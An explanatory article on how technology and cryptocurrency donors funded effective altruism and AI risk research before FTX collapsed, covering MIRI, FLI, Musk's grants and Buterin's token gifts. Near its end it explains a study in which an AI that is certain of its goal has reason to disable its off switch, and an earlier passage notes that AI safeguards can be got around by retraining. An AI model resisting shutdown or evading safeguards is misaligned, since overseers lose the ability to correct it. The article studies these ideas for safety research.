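# Technology billionaires and investors as patrons of effective altruism and AI risk research before the collapse of FTX

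## Effective altruism, AI risk and the ways rich donors gave

Between 2006 and November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, people who had made fortunes in technology and cryptocurrency funded much of effective altruism and much of the early research on risks from AI. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. The best-known donors are Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal; Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype; Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX; Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who gives together with his wife Cari Tuna; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX. Venture capital firms also played a part by buying the shares that made Bankman-Fried rich on paper.

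All of these people are commonly called patrons of the movement, but the term covers very different kinds of support, from gifts and investments to introductions and public praise.

### What the terms mean

The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, defines it in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) as both an intellectual project and a practical one. The intellectual project is to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and the practical project is to act on the answer. He tentatively takes "good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally.

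MacAskill defined effective altruism in terms of a given amount of resources and left out any claim about how much a person ought to give. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent wanted such a claim left out. On this definition, a billionaire who gives away 1 per cent of a fortune with great care is practising effective altruism, while someone who gives half a modest salary to a badly chosen charity is not. Many members hold themselves to more than the definition requires, and by 2019 over 3,500 people had pledged at least a tenth of their income for life.

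Effective altruists usually look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected. Malaria is the standard example. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's own website, insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500, while governments in rich countries typically spend over $1 million to save one. AI risk drew effective altruists largely because it was neglected. Even now, only a few thousand researchers work on keeping advanced AI in line with human values, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making it more powerful.

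AI risk research is work on preventing severe harm from very capable AI systems. Its central technical question, the alignment problem, is how to ensure that such systems keep furthering human values once they match or exceed human abilities. Two arguments shaped the early field. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system can be highly intelligent and still have almost any goal, so intelligence does not guarantee decency. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources or protection from being switched off. The field also includes policy research on how companies and governments should handle the technology, even if someone solves the technical problem.

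Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is "a key moral priority of our time", a phrase that Steele (2022), in *'Longtermism'*, takes from MacAskill, who coined the name in 2017. MacAskill's first version made long-run effects the most important thing about any action, a view now called strong longtermism. If future people count as much as present ones, and there may be enormous numbers of them, then the risk of AI ending or permanently damaging civilisation outranks most other problems. People can also worry about AI without being longtermists, because it might harm people alive today.

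Seventeen people in and around Oxford voted for the name "effective altruism" in December 2011, while choosing what to call a new umbrella charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. No movement by that name existed when Thiel supported an AI risk institute in 2006, so it makes sense to describe his money as early funding for AI risk research rather than for effective altruism.

Earning to give means choosing a well-paid career in order to donate much of the income. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours did the most to spread the idea. According to its *Why and how to earn to give*, the job should at least be harmless, and donors typically give 20 to 50 per cent of their salary. Its worked example is Jeff Kaufman, a Google software engineer who earned $250,000 and gave away half. The $125,000 would nearly cover the salaries of two charity directors at $65,000 each, and Kaufman still had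 more to live on than either of them would. 80,000 Hours concedes that there may be no good director who needs the money. Kaufman left Google in 2022 to work on detecting pandemics.

John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, taught an earlier version of the idea in the eighteenth century, telling congregations to gain, save and give all they could. But few of the large donors in the years before FTX collapsed followed it. Thiel, Musk and Moskovitz got rich first and looked for causes afterwards. Bankman-Fried was the exception, and he also argued for taking very large risks with the money.

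### How Oxford and the Bay Area came to overlap

At Oxford the three interests overlapped in offices and, to a surprising extent, in people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005 to study big questions about civilisation's prospects, with money from the technology author James Martin. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history that Anders Sandberg, who worked at the institute, wrote after it closed, describes AI as one concern among several until Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI kept growing. That chapter became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. Toby Ord, a researcher at the institute, founded Giving What We Can with MacAskill in 2009 to collect pledges for effective charities. Ideas went both ways, as effective altruists took up existential risk and the institute began choosing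 topics by asking where its own work would make the most difference.

The Californian side started with AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had set up the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. It was linked to Oxford through *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about clear thinking that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute helped start in November 2006. LessWrong, the forum where the "rationalist" community formed, grew out of that blog. According to the encyclopedia entry *Rationalist community*, the community is especially active around San Francisco. Yudkowsky also spoke at the Oxford institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophes.

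Separately, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked in finance, founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 because they could not find decent data on what charities achieved. Moskovitz and Tuna met Karnofsky while looking for ways to give, and their partnership with him brought their Facebook fortune into a movement that had been short of money.

In *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, Anthis (2022) identifies four communities that merged between 2008 and 2012: the Oxford charities, GiveWell with its donors, the Singularity Institute with LessWrong, and Felicifia, a small web forum for utilitarians (people who judge acts by their effect on total wellbeing). Felicifia's users included MacAskill, Ord and a young Bankman-Fried, which shows how small this world was before the large sums arrived. Anthis was a regular there and may give it more weight than others would.

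By the summer of 2015, the merger of effective altruism and AI risk was plain to see. The movement held its main conference at Google's campus in Mountain View, and HuffPost's *Elon Musk To Address 'Nerd Altruists' At Google HQ* announced Musk as a speaker. The journalist Dylan Matthews attended and came away worried, writing that effective altruism had begun with global poverty and was "becoming more and more about funding computer science research" to prevent an AI catastrophe. Some effective altruists replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that the criticisms deserved to be taken seriously, but that the movement had always been meant to challenge received wisdom about causes.

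In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked why the movement's ideas had caught on with clever young people. MacAskill guessed that altruism is "like a luxury good", easier for people with secure prospects, and that arguments combining abstract puzzles with real decisions appeal to "nerds". He also granted that people with technical training may lean too readily towards technological fixes. These are the impressions of someone who did much of the recruiting, and Cowen's question was not specifically about technical people, but they fit the technology donors rather well.

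### How each route of support works

The simplest way to give is a direct gift, in which the donor transfers money, shares or cryptocurrency to a charity and gets nothing back except, usually, a tax deduction and some goodwill. A gift of shares or tokens has both a nominal value, based on the quoted price, and a realised value, which is the amount the charity gets by selling them.

A donor's control over a gift depends on the conditions attached. A restricted gift must go to a named project, while the charity decides how to spend an unrestricted one. Sandberg recalls that in its early years the Future of Humanity Institute had to research less relevant topics to pay its bills, because academic funders wanted recognisable academic papers. Later, large unrestricted grants let it follow its own priorities. Even without conditions, a donor who might give again has influence, especially over a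 small institute with one big supporter. A few donors have let someone else choose the recipients. Tallinn gave the computer scientist Scott Aaronson $200,000 to pass on to charities of Aaronson's choice.

In a matching challenge, a rich donor picks the eligible charities and promises to match other people's gifts to them dollar for dollar, up to a limit. The other givers therefore determine how much of the promised money the donor gives. Thiel made such an offer to guests at a 2010 event for eight unusual organisations, including the Singularity Institute. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* gives the limit as $1,000 per organisation per guest, so each guest could draw at most $8,000 from Thiel. With roughly 200 people in the room, the offer could cost him at most about $1.6 million.

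If a matching donor would have given the full sum regardless, the match has not really doubled the small giver's dollar. Matching drives can still help a charity keep its tax status. An American charity that wants to remain a public charity normally has to show broad public support, and one donor's very large gifts count towards that only up to a cap. Raising more in small gifts therefore lets a charity accept more from large donors while keeping that status. Fundraisers for the Singularity Institute made this case to small donors during a matching drive in 2011.

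A call for proposals puts more distance between the donor and the research. The donor gives a lump sum to an intermediary, which announces a topic, invites applications and pays the applicants whom reviewers rank highest. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, ran such a programme on AI safety in 2015, mainly with Musk's money. Researchers at the Oxford institute won $1.8 million from it. The donor chooses the subject and the intermediary, but after that the reviewers' judgement counts for more than the donor's, which is sensible when the donor cannot tell good technical work from bad.

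A private foundation with a staffed adviser suits a donor who expects to give for decades. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, holds and pays out the money. A separate organisation, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), employs the people who investigate causes and write up the case for each grant. The donors delegate nearly all of the work to Open Philanthropy but make the final decisions. Its grant pages reflect this division. In Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute — General Support* (2016), for example, the staff "recommended" $100,000.

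Donors also keep most of the money until they choose to give it, so committed funds, the wealth they say they will give, can be much larger than deployed funds, the grants made in a given year. In 2019, MacAskill put Good Ventures' potential assets at $14 billion and its grants at over $200 million a year, or about 1.5 per cent of those assets. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 per cent of their assets annually, but the rule covers only what donors have already put in, not shares that a founder still owns and intends to give.

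Venture investment is different from giving. A venture firm raises a fund from limited partners, typically pension funds, university endowments and rich families, who promise the money and let the firm choose the companies. The firm buys shares in young companies and hopes to sell them for many times the price. It usually charges around 2 per cent a year and keeps about a fifth of any profit; the rest goes to the limited partners. If a company fails, the firm takes a write-down, a formal cut in the recorded value of its holding, and most of the loss falls on the limited partners. An investor has a shareholder's rights for as long as it holds the shares, and often negotiates a seat on the board.

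An investment in a founder's company can make the founder look far richer as a philanthropist, even though none of the money goes to charity. Suppose a firm pays $100 million for 1 per cent of a company. That price implies the whole company is worth $10 billion, so a founder who owns half of it now has $5 billion on paper, though the firm's cash went to the company. If the founder has promised to give everything away, the funds committed to the movement grow by billions without any donation. Something close to this happened in July 2021, when a funding round valued FTX at $18 billion. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* soon counted the founders' new wealth among the funds committed to effective altruism, but warned that the price would probably crash if they tried to sell much of their stake.

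### Giving, investing and praising

Donors give up their money permanently. Investors exchange money for something that may be worth more later, and a firm with limited partners has a duty to them to seek that gain. Praise costs no money and gives the speaker no decision-making power, though it may attract readers, recruits or other donors.

Endorsing a movement's ideas, funding its work and sharing its philosophy are easily confused because one person can do all three. Musk endorsed MacAskill's book on longtermism in August 2022, but no money changed hands, and the endorsement is not evidence that Musk was funding MacAskill's work. Similarly, Musk's grants to AI safety researchers in 2015 do not show that he was a longtermist. Charities also praise donors. 80,000 Hours used to feature Bankman-Fried on its page about earning to give, and has since said that it is ashamed of having promoted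 him.

Some investments have a charitable purpose even though they may earn a profit. Open Philanthropy, for example, invested early in Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based burgers, to reduce factory farming. The firms that bought stakes in FTX, however, were making ordinary venture investments, whatever they thought of its founder's plans for the proceeds.

### Timeline

- 2006: Thiel matches other people's gifts to the Singularity Institute.
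- May 2007: Thiel backs a further $400,000 matching challenge, announced in Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007).
- 2011: Moskovitz and Tuna found Good Ventures, and effective altruism gets its name.
- 2015: FLI awards its first AI safety grants, mainly with Musk's money.
- December 2015: Musk and others announce OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory.
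- 2018: Open Philanthropy makes a £13.3 million grant to the Future of Humanity Institute.
- 2019: Bankman-Fried launches FTX.
- May 2021: Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives cryptocurrency to AI risk institutes.
- July 2021: Investors value FTX at $18 billion.
- February 2022: The FTX Foundation opens the Future Fund, its longtermist grantmaking arm.
- August 2022: MacAskill publishes *What We Owe the Future*, with Musk's praise.
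- 11 November 2022: FTX files for bankruptcy.

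## Gifts to the first AI risk institutes by Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin

MIRI and FLI depended on donations. According to the tax returns on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, FLI had no income from services in any year from 2014 to 2024, and until 2021 nearly all its money came from donations. It spent only $468,809 in 2020, so anyone with a technology fortune could easily have paid for the entire institute.

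MIRI had far more supporters, but only a few of them mattered much to its budget. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a public list of people and organisations that have given at least $5,000 and agreed to appear, gave the total number of contributors as 4,473 in November 2021. Three sources supplied over 70 per cent of the money from those who had given $5,000 or more: Open Philanthropy, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. All three began giving fairly late, and Peter Thiel was the main donor in the early years.

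### Thiel's matching gifts

Thiel's early support for the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, went toward matching other people's donations. In 2006 he offered to match up to $100,000, and in 2007 he put up $200,000 for the institute's $400,000 matching challenge.

MIRI's winter 2013 drive had a more complicated matching rule. Thiel added three dollars for every dollar from a new large donor, so a newcomer's $10,000 gift brought MIRI $40,000 in total.

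A three-to-one match raises less money than a one-to-one match if the matching pot is limited and donors would use it all either way. With a pot of $240,000 and a one-to-one match, other people have to give $240,000 to use it up, and the charity ends with $480,000. At three to one, eight newcomers giving $10,000 each use up the same pot, and the charity ends with $320,000. It receives $160,000 less but gains eight people who have made a first large gift and might make another. That can be a sensible trade for an institute that relies heavily on one supporter, and in this case the supporter was about to stop giving.

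MIRI credits Thiel's charitable foundation, the Thiel Foundation, with giving $1,627,000 in total. The matches of 2006 and 2007 account for at most $300,000 of that, so most of the money came later. Almost all of it must have come before 2015, because in 2021 MIRI listed the foundation among the larger donors who had given less than $500 since the start of 2015. Thiel was thus an important early donor who stopped funding MIRI before the field became well funded.

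Thiel helped in other ways while he was involved. Reason's interview with him, *'Technology Is at the Center'*, opens at a party in his San Francisco house in September 2007, attended by perhaps 100 people from the technology world. It was the eve of the second annual Singularity Summit, a conference about machines that might surpass human intelligence. The interviewer introduced Thiel as an adviser to the Singularity Institute. The institute had hardly any money, and meeting wealthy people at the party may have helped it as much as a modest donation, though nobody seems to have recorded what the evening raised. Thiel also spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit, in 2013.

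### What Thiel says he was funding

In a talk to the Oxford Union, excerpted in *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), Thiel recalled that around 2003 people in these circles still told a hopeful story about AI. They thought a computer as smart as any human would be somewhat dangerous and would take hard work to make friendly, but they wanted it built. He said the Singularity Institute had pushed "a sort of accelerationist utopian technology", with a little care taken along the way.

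By 2015, when Thiel got back in touch with many of the people involved, they no longer seemed to him to be pushing AI as fast as before. In his view, the institute had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp" and had moved from transhumanism, the hope of using technology to go beyond human limits, towards wanting to slow AI down. He saw confirmation in an April 2022 post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and should aim to die with slightly more dignity.

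Thiel's memory may not be fully reliable, since he was speaking some sixteen years after the first match and had come to dislike where the institute ended up. He is right that Yudkowsky started the institute to hasten the arrival of very capable AI. But Yudkowsky had changed his mind by about 2005, before Thiel's 2006 match, and the 2007 challenge that Thiel half-funded was meant to raise money for research on "stable self-improving systems", which is a safety goal. Thiel's own account also includes the hard work of making AI friendly. Most likely, he and the institute agreed on the research but disagreed, perhaps without realising it, about its purpose. Thiel seems to have seen safety work as something that would let people go ahead and build very capable AI, while Yudkowsky increasingly saw it as a reason not to build it yet.

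The blogger who transcribed the talk supplied the phrase "second thoughts" and called that framing speculative. In the passage, Thiel complains about what became of the institute but does not say he regrets the gifts. His view of the argument has also shifted. On Joe Rogan's podcast in August 2024, he said he thought effective altruists were winning the arguments about AI this time.

### Reading MIRI's donor list

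The 2021 copy of MIRI's *Top Contributors* dates from almost exactly a year before FTX's bankruptcy. A newer copy, from 30 April 2026, is easier to find but misleading about the years before the collapse.

| Donor | Total by November 2021 | Total by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 | $5,411,216 |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | $1,627,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,085,447 | $1,631,447 |
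| Jed McCaleb | $773,137 | $773,137 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | not listed | $3,372,000 |

Tallinn has given very slightly more than Thiel according to the 2026 figures, but in November 2021 Thiel's total was still about 50% higher than Tallinn's. The totals for Thiel, Buterin and McCaleb were the same on both dates, so either copy can be used for them.

MIRI says that its figures for recent donors include "matching funds leveraged", meaning money that a matching donor added because of their gift. A donor whose $10,000 gift Thiel matched three to one could therefore be listed as giving $40,000. If the Thiel Foundation's total also includes Thiel's $30,000, adding up the list counts that money twice, so shares calculated from the list, including the 70 per cent above, are approximate.

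A bigger problem is that MIRI's published list includes only donors who wish to be recognised, so it omits the largest one, an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. This investor had given about $16.6 million by the end of 2021, compared with $14.8 million from Open Philanthropy, which heads the list.

McCaleb, the least famous of the people in the table, created Mt. Gox, an early bitcoin exchange, and later helped found the cryptocurrency companies Ripple and Stellar. Loren Merritt, who is little known outside the field, was close behind him in 2021 with $750,000. Some smaller donors are better known for their writing than their money, such as Scott Siskind, the author of the blog Slate Star Codex, who gave $45,500. Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, which later became notorious, gave $113,226, less than a tenth of what Thiel gave.

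### Jaan Tallinn: from Skype to a fund of his own

Tallinn was one of the engineers who built Skype, the internet calling service that eBay bought in 2005. A few years after the sale he read Yudkowsky's essays on AI, contacted him and began to support his institute. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. Oxford already had an institute working on the subject. Tallinn also co-founded FLI in 2014.

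Thiel influenced MIRI as an adviser and large donor, while Tallinn has had a formal say at FLI. Tallinn has sat on FLI's board since the institute began, and ProPublica's copies of its tax returns show no pay for him. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page is unusually frank in saying that donors do not influence its positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn", because he is a director. Many charities have donors on their boards. This lets donors learn how their money is being used without having to ask, but it also makes it hard to distinguish a donor's wishes from the charity's own judgement.

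Tallinn later gave much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he supplies most of its money. A panel of evaluators rates the applicants before the donors decide on the grants. This gives Tallinn more opinions than he could form alone, and applicants have to convince several people. According to the EA Forum, FLI has received $500,000 from the fund.

The fund's $3,372,000 in gifts to MIRI and those in Tallinn's own name total about $5 million by 2026, close to Buterin's total, although not all of the fund's money is Tallinn's. As of November 2021, the fund was not on MIRI's list, and Tallinn's personal total was $546,000 lower than it is now. For most of this period he was one of several mid-sized supporters of MIRI, a smaller role than the current totals might suggest. His dealings with the wider movement also included a loan to Alameda.

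### Cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI in 2017 and 2021

Cryptocurrency prices rose steeply in 2017, and some of the large holders had been reading Yudkowsky for years. The anonymous investor gave MIRI $1.01 million that year in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Buterin gave what MIRI later called "major support" in its 2017 fundraiser. A biography, *Vitalik Buterin*, records a gift to MIRI of ether worth $763,970. By MIRI's figures, Buterin had given about $1.03 million before 2021, so this gift would be roughly three quarters of that total.

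Buterin received a Thiel Fellowship in 2014, according to the same biography. Thiel, MIRI's earlier patron, uses these grants to pay young people to skip or leave university and build something. By the end of 2021, Buterin had given MIRI more than three times as much as Thiel had.

MIRI received two much larger gifts in May 2021, and MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* sets out the terms. The anonymous investor gave 3,001 MKR, the voting tokens of MakerDAO, a project that runs a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady price). MIRI sold them for $15,592,829, or about $5,200 each. Buterin then unexpectedly sent 1,050 ether worth $4,378,159.

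Under the terms of the MKR gift, MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. In a newsletter, MIRI compared the arrangement to a multi-year grant. A small institute that suddenly receives $15.6 million may hire too quickly and be unable to pay salaries once the money runs out. The cap made that less likely and gave MIRI a predictable source of income for five years, while leaving it free to choose its research.

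MIRI sold the MKR after receiving it, so its spending plan was in dollars. If it had kept the tokens and sold $2.5 million worth each year, its budget would have depended on the price of MKR, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply in 2022.

Buterin's gift to MIRI was a fairly small part of what he gave away within a few days. He sent GiveWell 13,292 ether, more than twelve times what he sent to MIRI, and also gave away a huge quantity of joke cryptocurrencies that he had never asked for.

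### The Shiba Inu tokens

In August 2020 someone using the name Ryoshi created Shiba Inu, a "meme coin", which is a cryptocurrency whose appeal comes mostly from a joke (in this case about a breed of dog). Ryoshi sent half of all the coins to Buterin. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) describes this as partly a dare. Ryoshi wrote that there is "no greatness without vulnerability" and that the coin would survive as long as Buterin did not sell. The creators of other meme coins also sent him coins. As long as he left them alone, the creators could treat half of their coins as out of circulation and use his name in advertising. Prices rose sharply in the spring of 2021, and the coins in his wallet were soon worth billions of dollars on paper.

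On 12 May 2021 Buterin said he had sent more than 50 trillion Shiba coins, along with some other tokens, to a Covid relief fund for India. At quoted prices the gift was worth about $1.2 billion. The Shiba price promptly fell by 33 per cent. Two other meme coins that he gave away, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, fell by 44 and 57 per cent. Kris Marszalek, who ran the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that the real dollar amount was probably much lower, because there were too few buyers for 50 trillion coins.

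A quoted price is the price of the last trade, which may have been tiny. Someone selling a large holding has to sell first to the buyers who will pay most, then to those who will pay less. Suppose a charity receives 1,000 tokens quoted at $1, a gift with a nominal value of $1,000. If buyers will take 200 tokens at $1, 300 at 70 cents and 500 at 40 cents, the charity collects $200, $210 and $200, a realised value of $610. Selling slowly can help, because new buyers may turn up, but the price can also collapse before the charity has finished. And when everyone knows that a big seller is coming, as they did with Shiba Inu, some holders will try to sell first.

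FLI also received Shiba tokens. InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks the funding of advocacy groups, puts Buterin's 2021 gift of cryptocurrency to FLI at $665.8 million. This gift must have made up almost all of FLI's income that year, since ProPublica lists total contributions of $670.5 million. FLI had raised $482,479 the year before.

In a March 2026 post on X, which Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes and summarises, Buterin said he had assumed FLI would manage to cash out only $10 million to $25 million of the tokens. That would have been 1.5 to 4 per cent of their nominal value. In fact, he said, FLI got about $500 million, or 20 to 50 times what he had expected.

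FLI's tax return for 2021, which records a loss of $123.6 million on sales of assets, gives a rough check on his figure of $500 million. If the whole loss came from Buterin's tokens, FLI got about $542 million for coins it had valued at $665.8 million, a little over 80 per cent. His round figure would make it 75 per cent. The two figures are close enough to support each other, and both suggest that Marszalek's warning, though reasonable, was too pessimistic in FLI's case. FLI ended 2021 with net assets of $537.1 million, more than 220 times what it had a year earlier and enough to last over a thousand years at its 2020 rate of spending.

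The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not hold Buterin's gift for long. Its *Statements of Financial Position* show that during 2022 it granted $372.7 million to other charitable organisations and lost $150.8 million on its investments. It spent only about $6.3 million on its own programmes and management, and finished the year with $11.6 million. Together with the 2021 loss on sales, the investment loss came to about $274 million, roughly 40 per cent of the tokens' original quoted value of $665.8 million. That value is therefore a poor measure of what the gift did for AI risk research, and even $500 million better reflects what FLI received for the tokens than what it spent on the work.

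Some of Buterin's gift has continued to support the Future of Life Institute (FLI), apparently while held by other organisations. FLI says the donation serves partly as an endowment, which covered the gap between its income and its spending of about $17 million in 2024. But FLI's own net assets were only $1.2 million at the start of that year. Its 2024 tax return records $21.1 million in contributions, while FLI counts only $85,000 from individual and new donors. The simplest explanation is that related organisations hold the endowment and pay FLI from it each year. If so, the tax returns record some of Buterin's money as a contribution twice, in 2021 and again when it comes back to FLI.

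### What Buterin was backing, and his break with FLI

Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he "fully identified as EA" when he got the Shiba tokens. Yet he spread the gifts widely, and the largest share went to global public health. He explained this by distinguishing two versions of effective altruism. He had picked up his own version online from LessWrong, Slate Star Codex and GiveWell, so he was happy to fund both bednets and AI safety. He associated the other version, which focused much more on AI, with people who met in person in Berkeley.

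He was still worried about AI. In 2023 he had put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at around 10 per cent, and in the 2024 interview he lowered it to 8 or 9 per cent. But he also feared that an organisation given enough power to prevent an AI disaster might itself become a tyranny that nobody could escape, and he thought many people who distrust AI safety campaigners have the same fear.

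That fear is central to Buterin's complaint about FLI. According to Bitcoinist, FLI had shown him a plan in 2021 that covered all the major existential risks, including biological and nuclear ones, as well as work to promote peace and help people find out what is true. He liked its breadth. In March 2026 he said that FLI had since turned to large-scale political and cultural campaigning on AI, and he set out how far his approach now differed from theirs. He warned that political action backed by large pools of money can solve problems in a way that is "both authoritarian and fragile", even when nobody intends it.

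His example was FLI's approach to engineered diseases, which he described as building safeguards into AI models and DNA synthesis machines to block dangerous requests. He argued that people can get around such safeguards, for instance by retraining the model. Anyone who relied on them completely would then be drawn towards banning open-source AI, and later towards helping one supposedly good company dominate the world, which the rest of the world would treat as a threat. Someone can support safeguards without supporting either of those later steps, but the argument does explain why he would want to keep his distance from an institute he largely paid for while still taking AI risk seriously.

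Buterin gave up control over the money when he donated it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls the donation "large and unconditional" and says that Buterin, its largest donor by far, has no formal or informal role in its decisions. FLI says this protects its independence. The principle is hard to fault, since critics would surely object if a cryptocurrency billionaire directed an AI policy group. But Buterin expected to give $25 million at most, so he had little reason to negotiate terms. If he had known that the tokens would bring in $500 million, he might well have asked for a cap like the one on MIRI's MKR, or split the gift among more institutes. He still agrees with FLI on some things, and in the same post he praised the "Pro-human AI declaration", an FLI-backed statement that calls for keeping humans in charge.

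## Elon Musk's grants, his funding of OpenAI and his praise for longtermism

In January 2015, long before Buterin's tokens arrived, Elon Musk promised FLI $10 million to pass on to AI safety researchers. The institute was then about a year old. Musk later gave roughly $38 million to OpenAI, and in August 2022 he recommended a book on longtermism to his 108 million Twitter followers. People tend to cite all three as proof that he backed effective altruism. The FLI money is the best evidence, although other people chose where it went.

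### The Puerto Rico meeting

FLI held its first conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015), the aim was to find research directions that would bring out the benefits of AI while avoiding the pitfalls. Jaan Tallinn paid for the meeting, according to CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre on existential risk that he co-founded. Musk, already an adviser to the centre, took part.

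The meeting led to a paper on research priorities and a mild open letter. The letter argued that AI now worked well enough for researchers to start studying how to make it "robust and beneficial", and people could sign it without believing that AI might wipe out humanity. Signatories included research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

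Musk's own view was much darker. He had called AI humankind's "biggest existential threat", as Futurism reported. But when he announced his gift on 15 January, he appealed to the signatories' authority. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in a statement quoted in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015), adding that he agreed with them. Given his fears, he might have paid for such research anyway. Still, Tallinn's meeting, which cost Tallinn far less than $10 million, gave Musk a list of topics and an institute willing to run the programme.

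### How FLI chose the projects

The Future of Life Institute opened applications on 22 January and planned to name the winners by 1 July, which is very fast for academic funding. Under the rules in its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), small teams could ask for about $100,000 to $500,000 for a project of up to three years, and larger groups could ask for up to $1.5 million to set up a centre on AI policy. Applicants first sent a short summary. A panel invited the most promising applicants to write a full proposal, outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially, and a second panel ranked them.

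FLI limited the grants to research on making AI more robust or beneficial, rather than more capable. It gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was at the time. It also warned that projects suited to its grants would generally be poor candidates for government or corporate funding. Effective altruists look for neglected problems in much the same way, and FLI's scoring rule, expected positive impact per dollar, also closely resembled their approach.

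The money went through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. This is an account at a public charity, which legally owns the money and makes the grants, while an adviser recommends who should get them. As the adviser, FLI could concentrate on judging research and leave much of the paperwork to the foundation.

Musk capped the first round of grants from his gift at $6 million, and FLI had to pay it out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. This made it hard to spend in full. If FLI chose three-year projects costing $1.5 million a year and one-year projects costing $500,000, it would spend the full $2 million in the first year but leave $500,000 unspent in each of the next two. According to Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000 to the round, many applicants agreed to spread their work over a longer period to get around the problem.

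On 1 July the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced about $7 million in awards to 37 teams, about one in eight applicants. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* gives the number of applicants as nearly 300, while its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives it as over 300.

The Future of Life Institute's $7 million figure was for planned awards. Its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million for the same round. If that includes Open Philanthropy's contribution, Musk's share was about $5.3 million. A second round followed in July 2018. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists ten grants totaling $2 million from the same pledge, for work on AI with broad, human-like abilities. The two rounds account for between $7.3 million and $8 million of the $10 million Musk promised.

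### Four of the funded projects

The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom at Oxford for a joint research centre with Cambridge. It was the most that the rules allowed and more than a fifth of the round's total. Bostrom's team proposed to develop policies for governments and companies before anyone could build AI that surpassed people in all areas. They cited nuclear fission, where policy had come after the technology and catastrophic risks had resulted. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced that the grant would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on the subject. Musk advised the Cambridge partner, though the published procedure left the ranking of proposals to the review panel.

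Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, won $342,727 to study how machines could learn what people want. *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016) describes the main result, a model that Russell's group named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The model is a two-player game between a person and a robot. The robot's only goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and has to infer them from what the person does. It treats a request as evidence, but not proof, of what the person wants. If King Midas had asked such a robot to turn everything to gold, it would have guessed that he did not want his food included.

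The same group used the model to study whether a robot would let someone switch it off. Suppose the robot has a plan and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth minus 10. If the robot goes straight ahead, the expected value is 2 (6 minus 4). If it announces the plan first, a sensible owner will allow the plan when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, which raises the expected value to 6. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. A robot that is certain the plan is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting, and it has a reason to disable the switch if the owner might press it by mistake. So the robot accepts correction because it is uncertain about its goal. The result depends on the owner being a reasonably good judge of the plan, which may be unrealistic when the robot is far cleverer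 than the owner.

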